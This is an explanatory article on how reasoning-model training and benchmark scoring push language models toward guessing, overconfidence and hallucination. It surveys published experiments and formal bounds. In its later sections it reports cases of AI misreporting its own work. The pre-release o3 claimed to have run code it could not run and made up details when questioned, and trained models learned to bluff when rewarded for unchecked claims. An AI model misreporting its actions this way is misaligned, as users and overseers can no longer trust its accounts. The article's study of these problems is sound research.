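If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an average reward of 0.3. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the average falls to 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and the model would do better to abstain.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average reward for a guess with a 30% chance |
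|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

### How training acts on these rewards

The model doesn't have to do this calculation. GRPO and the related methods that *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes have the same effect by reinforcing responses with above-average rewards.

In this example, a model gives sixteen responses to a hard question. Six are "I don't know" and ten are guesses, of which three are right. The table gives the advantage that GRPO would assign to each kind of response, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, using the formula from DeepSeek's training.

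| | Right guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" | Average over all ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.29 |
| Penalty of 3 | +1.26 | −1.11 | +0.67 | −0.40 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the training update discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong guess, and it encourages guessing overall. With a penalty of 3, the update discourages guessing overall. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning used rewards without such a penalty.

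This pressure exists only if the sixteen responses include both an abstention and a correct guess. If all sixteen attempt an answer, the update can neither discourage abstaining nor teach it. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday at random sixteen times, at least one guess will be right only about 4% of the time. The other 96% of the time, every response earns 0 and the model learns nothing. So the pressure against abstaining comes mostly from questions the model has a fair chance of getting right.

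RLVR can therefore cause hallucinations about obscure facts only if the habit of guessing spreads from the training questions to others. Yin and colleagues trained models on school mathematics and then saw them invent more tools, which suggests that the habit can spread. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* attributes that result to a general policy of always producing an answer, which the models learned because only a number could earn a reward.

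### Why one answer takes over

The same reward also concentrates probability on a single answer. Suppose that a model meets many questions it can't tell apart, and that on each of them three candidate answers have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right. If the model samples answers in those proportions, it gives each one exactly as often as that answer is right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its average reward is

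$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38.$$

If it always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.5.

Training moves the model toward the higher reward. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives answer $i$, $p_i$ the chance that this answer is right, and $\bar r$ the model's average reward. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is

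$$q_i\,(p_i - \bar r).$$

At the start, the push is +0.06 for the first answer, −0.024 for the second and −0.036 for the third. The average reward can't exceed 0.5, so the push on the first answer stays positive until that answer has all the probability. The model then gives it every time, with an answer probability close to 1, and is right half the time. Its confidence, whether measured by answer probability or by agreement across samples, is 50 percentage points too high. The model is also more useful than before, because its accuracy has risen from 38% to 50%.

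The example works only if the model cannot tell the questions apart. If training repeats a single question, the program rewards only the true answer, and the model can learn that answer even if its initial probability was 0.2. Harmful sharpening happens when the model learns which answer is usually right and gives it for new questions without knowing which ones are exceptions.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that pure reward maximisation gives a model an incentive to put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model limits the effect. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) writes the combined objective as the chance of success minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference. In the three-answer example,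 the best policy under such a penalty is

$$q_i \propto q_i^{\text{ref}}\, e^{p_i/\beta}.$$

If the reference copy gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first answer ends up at 56% when $\beta$ is 1, 91% when it is 0.1, and almost 100% when it is 0.01. Training therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, but how far it gets depends on the settings and the length of training.

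*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment that shows this sort of change. GRPO training on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on AIME 2024. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model expressed nearly the same high confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy also improved, as expected from the example. The test set has only 30 problems, though the researchers sampled eight responses to each.

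Sharpening concerns the probabilities of the answers, and the reward does not depend on any confidence the model states in words. A response of "24, and I'm 99% sure" gets the same reward as "24, but I'm only 40% sure". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in the RLVR objective therefore discourages confident errors. The objective doesn't directly raise stated confidence either, so a model could become more or less overconfident in words as a side effect of other changes. That may be why Zeng and colleagues found slightly better calibration after reinforcement learning, while the small model that Damani and colleagues trained could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

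### Errors that come before any reward

The best-known version of the guessing argument is about tests and leaderboards. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors and that accuracy-based evaluation then discourages developers from removing them. They posted an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025, which three of the four authors wrote while at OpenAI.

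Their analysis of pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can serve as a crude classifier: look up the probability it assigns to a statement, and call the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold. Let $\text{err}$ be the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random false ones ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). If $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly produce, then

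$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta.$$

The middle term is small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

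Facts that appear once matter because of an estimate from Alan Turing's work, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, then about a fifth of the birthdays that a similar text would mention next are ones the model has never seen. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that no learning method can avoid this. A birthday missing from the training text can't influence the trained model, so the proof can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training.

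With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts that appear once, the full result is that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min|\mathcal E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

For birthdays, with $s$ = 20% and a billion examples, the bound is about 19% minus $\delta$. With a million examples, it would be about 8%. The rule that a model errs on at least a fifth of birthdays therefore holds only for very large training sets.

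A base model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but training it to imitate text doesn't encourage this. People who write about birthdays mostly know them, so a model that matches their text will state a date about as often as they do. Adding more expressions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because this teaches the model how often writers abstain but not which facts it lacks.

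The theory doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though most books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places and so few should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. They put miscounted letters in the same category of errors, and their 2025 paper notes that reasoning models count letters correctly, so a chain of thought can fix some errors of this kind.

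These limits apply to pretrained models, and later training can make a model abstain. In a talk about Kalai and colleagues' work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. He said it persists because of tests that penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

To find out how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests that appeared on four influential leaderboards in 2025. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for expressing uncertainty. On SWE-bench, where models try to fix real software problems, a model that submits a broken fix scores the same as one that admits it couldn't find a fix.

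The tenth test, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests out of 10. The model is told to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language models also sometimes grade long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards making up an answer.

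Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues don't consider calibration error a measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

The review covers a small sample from mid-2025, and scoring has changed somewhat since. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that does the same. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can solve the problem, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms based on scores from many tests, most of which still reward guessing.

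One experiment illustrates the problem by running GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA, first with the usual prompt and then with one that tells the model to make its best guess. Its figures for the usual prompt differ somewhat from those OpenAI published in 2025.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
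| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

As in OpenAI's figures, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini with the usual prompt, but GPT-5-mini is more accurate when both models guess. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got only about 6 of those right, so it had been declining questions it would nearly always have gotten wrong. Ranking models by accuracy alone penalizes it for declining them. The experiment also shows that a model's willingness to guess isn't fixed, since one line in a prompt can almost eliminate its abstentions.

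### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", test questions that state how the examiner will score errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do. Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers and told students so. The 2025 version of the paper called the same idea "explicit confidence targets".

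A rubric can penalize wrong answers or reward abstaining. Suppose that abstaining earns $t$, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 0 for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, and under either rubric a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

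Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for stating the penalty for errors in a test's instructions. Developers are unlikely to agree on a single hidden penalty, since the harm of an error depends on the use. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best for every use unless it is always right, whereas a model that is given the penalty can adjust to each use. Kalai and colleagues want to add these instructions to established tests such as SWE-bench instead of creating another hallucination benchmark.

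Their experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The paper gives accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 for the same responses, so we can calculate the shares of wrong answers and abstentions. The next table shows these shares for the usual prompt, without a stated rule.

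| Without → with the consistency check | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every nonzero penalty tested. Scores also improved at zero penalty, but there the researchers replaced the check with a different procedure that picks the better of two answers, because abstaining gains nothing when wrong answers carry no penalty.

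With a penalty of 1 and no consistency check, telling the models about the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. It could also mean that a model estimated its chances reasonably well but didn't apply the rule.

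### Do models follow the rule?

In several later tests, the stated penalty had almost no effect on models' behavior. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, then asked them to state their confidence and either answer or abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed across the whole range of penalties.

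The table shows some of their results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. The team scaled the scores to adjust for the size of the penalty. The last column shows the score each model would have had if a program had used the model's stated confidence to make the decision for it.

| | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score from applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
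| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, so these models' stated confidence implied that they should have declined many of the questions they answered. DeepSeek's thinking mode stated lower confidence than its ordinary mode but also answered questions that its stated confidence implied it should decline. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Even when the program made the decisions, the scores stayed negative because the models were too confident in many wrong answers.

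These results are hard to reconcile with the *Nature* experiment, where models did respond to the stakes. The questions and most of the models differed. The *Nature* rubrics also rewarded abstaining, although a small check with penalties gave similar results.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the proposal with the same kind of rubric on twelve checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. In some conditions, Moon added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

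| Average abstention rate | No rule | Answer if over 50% sure | Over 75% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The threshold had almost no effect on how often the models abstained, but the wording had a huge one. Without the extra line, the models abstained slightly less when the rule became stricter. An evaluator who tried only the 75% threshold and saw abstention jump to 91% might conclude that a model was responding to the stakes, when it was mostly responding to a suggested phrase.

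Moon also showed models one of their own answers and told them the probability that it was right, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. The twelve checkpoints still hardly adjusted to the threshold. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, did adjust in this test, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. So a model can apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt and still not use the threshold to decide whether to answer.

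A program outside the model can enforce the threshold if it has a usable estimate of how likely the model is to be right. Moon used graded examples to convert the models' judgements of their own answers into probabilities, and had a program withhold any answer whose probability was below the threshold. The program let through answers to 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when the graded examples came from TriviaQA and the questions from PopQA, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than never answering.

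Moon's models all had at most 32 billion parameters, so the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment may well be better at following the rule. Kalai and colleagues also recommend testing a range of penalties, which would show whether a model adjusts its guessing to them. Stating the penalty in an open rubric doesn't ensure that it will.

### What the argument predicts

The theory in the *Nature* paper is about evaluation. OpenAI's summary of Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence which models and methods developers keep. That pressure applies equally to conventional and reasoning models, so it can't explain why one kind would guess more than the other. RLVR could explain a difference, because the score on each question directly changes the model's parameters. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* makes the same distinction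 and notes that a new scoring rule on a leaderboard would affect training only where developers train on the benchmark's own questions.

Selection by accuracy also can't be overwhelmingly strong, since a model that maximized accuracy would never abstain, and some leading models abstain often. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions under the usual prompt. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, a gain that a developer interested only in accuracy would have secured. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, with no stated threshold, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its estimated chance of being right was about 77%. A test-taker would behave the same way if each right answer earned one point and each error lost about 3.3.

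The argument predicts more guessing, which can happen without more false beliefs. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and declines the other 60. If training teaches it to guess, and a fifth of its guesses are correct, it will give 52 right answers and 48 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate will have risen from 0 to 48%, although it has learned nothing false. From o1 to o3, right answers on PersonQA increased and wrong answers increased by more, which looks like a milder case of this.

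A model that merely became more willing to guess should get more questions right, or at least no fewer, so a reward for guessing can't explain why DeepMath-Zero and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost so much accuracy. It also doesn't explain why the models that Atmakuru and Goyal trained became more likely to choose false statements from their own rewarded responses.

The argument is also better at explaining why a model answers than why it hides its doubts. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to "24" as to "24, but this is a guess", so the reward neither discourages nor encourages the warning. Users would be much less likely to mistake a labelled guess for a fact. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstained don't cover such hedged answers, and that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

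*The Missing "I Don't Know"* agrees that benchmarks should reward abstention but argues that this is not enough. It draws on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, who proved that a system must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic, if it always answers and gives consistent answers to reworded versions of a problem. A system can avoid this with a built-in ability to say "I don't know", which a change in scoring encourages but doesn't provide. The theorem applies to idealised systems that are more consistent than current models, so it can't be used to estimate how often a real one will err.

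Finally, the argument assumes that only correct answers earn a reward, and developers can change that. Shi and colleagues did so by adding unanswerable problems, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The low hallucination rates of some recent reasoning models suggest that commercial developers have also found methods. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A reward that gives 0 for both no answer and a wrong answer can't teach a model to prefer the first.

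## What else could make reasoning training harm reliability?

The guessing incentive explains why a model answers questions it should decline, but reasoning models also sometimes support a correct answer with invented evidence or claim to have run code that they never ran. The best-supported additional explanation is that an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so false statements on the way to a correct one aren't penalized. Researchers have also blamed unstable training, missing context and the lack of any reward for admitting failure, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

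### Right answers with unsupported reasons

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied unchecked steps in a medical model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model searches clinical guidelines, a drug database and research abstracts, writes a summary in which every claim should cite a retrieved passage, and then gives its answer. They first fine-tuned the model on worked examples with well-supported claims, then trained two versions with GRPO. The outcome-only version received a reward for every correct answer, while the full version received it only if the cited passages also supported every claim in the summary.

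| | After SFT | Outcome-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four medical tests | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims with no citation or an unsupportive one | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Correctness, 0–5 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Factual support, 0–5 | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points and nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. The correctness score rose by 0.60, while the score for factual support fell by 0.43. The average of five such scores still rose, which hid the decline. GPT-5.5 did the grading, and two physicians agreed with 91% of its verdicts on a sample of citations.

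In one case, the outcome-only model recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a diabetic man who had survived a heart attack. It retrieved one guideline and stated from memory that drugs in empagliflozin's class had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The true figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The recommendation was right, so the response earned the full reward.

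The same response gave a kidney-function limit that broadly agreed with the drug's label, but the claim counts as unsupported because it had no citation. The 31.8% therefore measures missing or faulty support, and the share of false claims may be much lower.

Under the full reward, a separate model estimates how likely the cited passages are to support each claim. If every estimate exceeds 0.7, a correct answer earns 1 plus half the average estimate. If any estimate falls short, the response gets no credit for a correct answer and loses 0.25. Two smaller terms discourage irrelevant and excessive searches. When the team removed only the checks on support, unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 28.5% and accuracy changed by a third of a point. Both versions used reinforcement learning, so this is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the unsupported claims.

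The outcome-only version made more unsupported claims than the original Qwen model, which left 17.7% of its claims unsupported when given retrieved passages. Forgetting what the worked examples taught it therefore can't fully explain the result. In a 14-billion-parameter version, unsupported claims also rose, from 15.2% after SFT to 30.5% after outcome-only training.

To see whether the models used what they retrieved, Chen and colleagues replaced the passages with ones retrieved for other questions. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points for the outcome-only model, 8.4 for the SFT model and 16.6 for the full model. These drops are approximate because the accuracies before the swap match the averages from the complete tests, while those after it come from a sample of 800 questions. But the outcome-only model's lead with irrelevant passages, 69.4% to 58.5%, is on the same questions, and it suggests that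 the model answered largely from memory. Answering from memory makes its citations a poor guide to why it gave an answer, but it also makes the model harder to mislead with bad search results.

These results resemble the joint effect sought in the survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, because a single stage of training improved one measure and worsened another. They don't meet the survey's matched test, because medical accuracy doesn't directly measure reasoning, and whether a claim is supported is a different question from whether it is true.

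### Chains of thought that don't matter

An outcome reward also provides no incentive for a useful chain of thought. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its chains of thought.

To measure causal importance, they cut off each chain at successive points and checked how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If cutting the chain makes no difference, the score is 0. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the chain and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if that model reaches the same answer both times.

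Causal importance decreased on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and sufficiency decreased on 17. On matrix puzzles, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning chains shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. On puzzles where both scores ended below 0.15, a copy trained to answer directly did about 5 points better than the one trained to reason, so the reasoning evidently contributed nothing to accuracy.

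Adding either property to the reward improved both, with little change in accuracy. Fine-tuning on 64 worked solutions before RLVR also helped. On eight puzzles where the chains had been nearly useless, sufficiency ended at about 0.65 with the worked solutions and below 0.1 without them.

These declines affected fewer than half of the puzzles, and the two measures usually rose where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A chain can also be irrelevant without containing anything false. But the study shows that users can't assume a detailed explanation is the reason for the answer, which fits the mismatches between chains and answers that Yao and colleagues found on trivia questions.

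### Noisy updates

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that outcome rewards make the training process itself unreliable. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a correct response produces an update of size $g$ and a wrong one produces none. The average update is $pg$ and its variance is $p(1-p)g^2$, so the noise relative to the average is

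$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right 1% of the time. Training on hard questions therefore has long stretches with no update and occasional large jumps. When $p$ is small, the ratio is large but the variance is close to zero under Li and Ng's formula, although they describe the variance as extremely high.

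Li and Ng derive two further problems. A model that rarely finds the right answer has to keep its outputs varied to find it, and most of those outputs are false. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a reward of 0 every time, so training doesn't update it and it keeps giving that answer. They call this a spurious local optimum.

None of this explains very well why hallucination would increase. Noise could as easily make a model more truthful as less. Variety would help a model find right answers, but the reward doesn't enforce it, and GRPO often reduces it, as when Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose above 0.98. A missing update leaves an existing error in place but doesn't create a new one.

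Li and Ng's evidence has similar gaps. They compared six pairs of models and found more hallucination in the reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. But four of the six reasoning models were distilled and had no reinforcement learning of their own, so noisy updates can't explain their decline. HaluEval here asked models to choose the factual answer from two options, so guessing would score about 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, so it probably often failed to give a usable reply, as in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. The paper also reports scores for o1 and GPT-4o, which weren't among the six pairs, and o1 did better on all three hallucination tests.

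Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the chain against Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise, and the average score is added to the reward for the answer. FSPO also adjusts the updates sentence by sentence. If a response has an advantage of +0.8, a contradicted sentence gets −0.8, so training makes that sentence less likely even though the response as a whole did well. The team trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with passages and 8,000 mathematics problems.

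| Before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38% → 58% | 48% → 83% | 40% → 52% | 36% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37% → 54% | 38% → 65% | 32% → 50% | 52% → 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26% → 41% | 37% → 67% | 12% → 42% | 33% → 68% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions would probably have produced some of these gains, so GRPO on the same data is a fairer comparison. FSPO did better than GRPO on both HaluEval and MATH-500. But FSPO gives the model more frequent feedback and rewards supported statements, so its success fits the explanation based on unchecked steps at least as well as the one based on noise.

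### The same training, different honesty

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence of instability. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a puzzle in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught the model to report its failures, then trained it by GRPO with a reward only for solving the puzzle. They repeated the GRPO training 20 times with different random seeds.

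The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. The share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the solving rate. In another experiment, the team changed only how the computer divided each batch of training data, which alters rounding errors but not the mathematics. The share of failures admitted then ranged from 19% to 85%.

Behaviour that training leaves unspecified seems to drift, and this isn't limited to failure reports. The researchers also taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to say it, and the phrase's frequency later ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

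This instability doesn't mean that honesty declines on average. The mean admission rate was 68% before training and 63% after, and half of the runs ended above the starting level. But it is a serious problem when comparing single models. Two models trained with the same recipe could differ by 50 percentage points in how often they admit failure, so a difference between two products may be partly due to chance. The main experiments used very small models. The spread persisted at 7 billion parameters and in eight runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, although the larger models' accuracy also varied more.

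### Claims of work that never happened

In April 2025, researchers at Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no access to a code tool. The model often claimed to have run Python code anyway. When users questioned this, it defended the claim by making up more details, such as which laptop it had supposedly used. Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about using a code tool more often than its conventional models did.

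Transluce could observe this behaviour but not the training behind it, so its explanations are hypotheses. One is the guessing incentive. Another is that o3 had learned to act as though it had a code tool because doing so helped on some training tasks. A third is that OpenAI's systems discard a reasoning model's chain of thought after each reply, so if a user later asks how the model reached its answer, it has no record of its reasoning and may make up a plausible account.

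Lost context could explain false accounts of earlier replies, but it can't explain why a model falsely claims in its first reply to have run code, because nothing has been discarded yet. A developer could easily test the lost-context explanation without retraining by leaving the earlier chains of thought in the conversation and seeing whether the false accounts disappear.

Halstead and Westover describe a case that suggests lost context isn't the whole explanation. When they asked o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written, it claimed to have done work beyond its abilities. They argue that its chain of thought showed the deception was intentional. They suggest that the cause is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies before answering. But they also list alternative hypotheses, and a chain of thought alone can't show which part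 of training caused the deception.

A simpler possibility is that training didn't reward honesty. GRPO may even discourage it slightly, because when some responses in a group succeed, it makes the failed ones less likely, including any admissions of failure they contain. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 groups where it could arise. When they shielded admissions from it in three pairs of training runs, the admission rate rose by 19 points on average. Across their 20 original runs, the rate fell only slightly on average, which suggests that other influences usually offset most of this pressure.

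The pressure is stronger if the reward pays for a claim that nobody has checked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a model that judges whether a program has a bug. It can prove that a bug exists by supplying an input on which the program fails, but no set of tests can prove that a program is correct. Suppose that the answer "correct" always earns $b$, that a valid proof of a bug earns $r$, and that the model's attempts at a proof succeed with probability $p$. On a buggy program, bluffing then pays better than trying whenever

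$$b > pr.$$

If the two rewards are equal, bluffing has a higher expected reward unless the model's proofs always succeed. If $r$ is twice $b$, attempting a proof is better when the model succeeds more than half the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No model ended up bluffing on nearly everything when $pr$ was greater than $b$. When $pr$ was smaller, most did, though some recovered because training improved their proofs before they stopped attempting them. As a control, the researchers replaced the proof checker with random rewards that had the same average. All nine random-reward runs with $pr$ below $b$ collapsed into bluffing, while five of the nine matching runs with a real checker ended mostly honest, usually after honesty fell sharply early in training.

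These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce bluffing, but the researchers deliberately rewarded unproved claims. A model trained only on mathematics problems with known answers has no such reward to exploit, but a coding agent rewarded whenever its program passes an incomplete set of tests may well have one.

### What the model still represents

All of these explanations leave open whether training damages a model's knowledge or only changes what it writes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined this using 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They planted errors in arithmetic solutions that the model had got right, for example by adding 3 to a number. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe on the model's hidden states to tell the corrupted solutions from the clean ones.

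The probes' AUROC for that kind of error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no clear trend. A different probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, reached 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the intermediate steps. Training had evidently changed how the model produced its answer, while its internal signal of a mistake barely changed.

The result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The first available checkpoint came 200 steps into training, so the study would have missed any change before that. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points over the remaining steps, which leaves little change in behaviour to explain. A successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain the information, which the model may not use. Results on planted arithmetic errors are also limited evidence about whether a model recognises an invented birthday.

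Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in models whose behaviour had changed much more. They trained a probe on hidden states from before reinforcement learning to tell solvable logic puzzles from unsolvable ones, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, even though their answers now treated unsolvable puzzles as solvable. But the hidden states had shifted enough that, with its original cut-off, the probe also classed 55–98% of the unsolvable puzzles as solvable.

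Other work suggests that stated confidence leaves out much of this information. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, at least in the models and task it covers, stated confidence mostly reflects whether an output looks plausible, while probes can detect that a model has been given corrupted input. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that hidden states predict which errors a model can correct, while its stated confidence does not.

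But training can also affect what a model knows. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models learned false statements from their own rewarded responses. The two findings don't conflict, because a model could keep a good internal signal for arithmetic mistakes and still learn particular falsehoods about the world.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different kinds of failure, and each suggests a change that should help if it is right.

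| Explanation | What should go wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing incentive | Fewer abstentions, with as many right answers or more | A penalty for wrong answers |
| Unchecked steps | Unsupported statements even when the answer is right | A check on each statement |
| Noisy updates | Large differences between repeated training runs | More responses per question, with the same reward |
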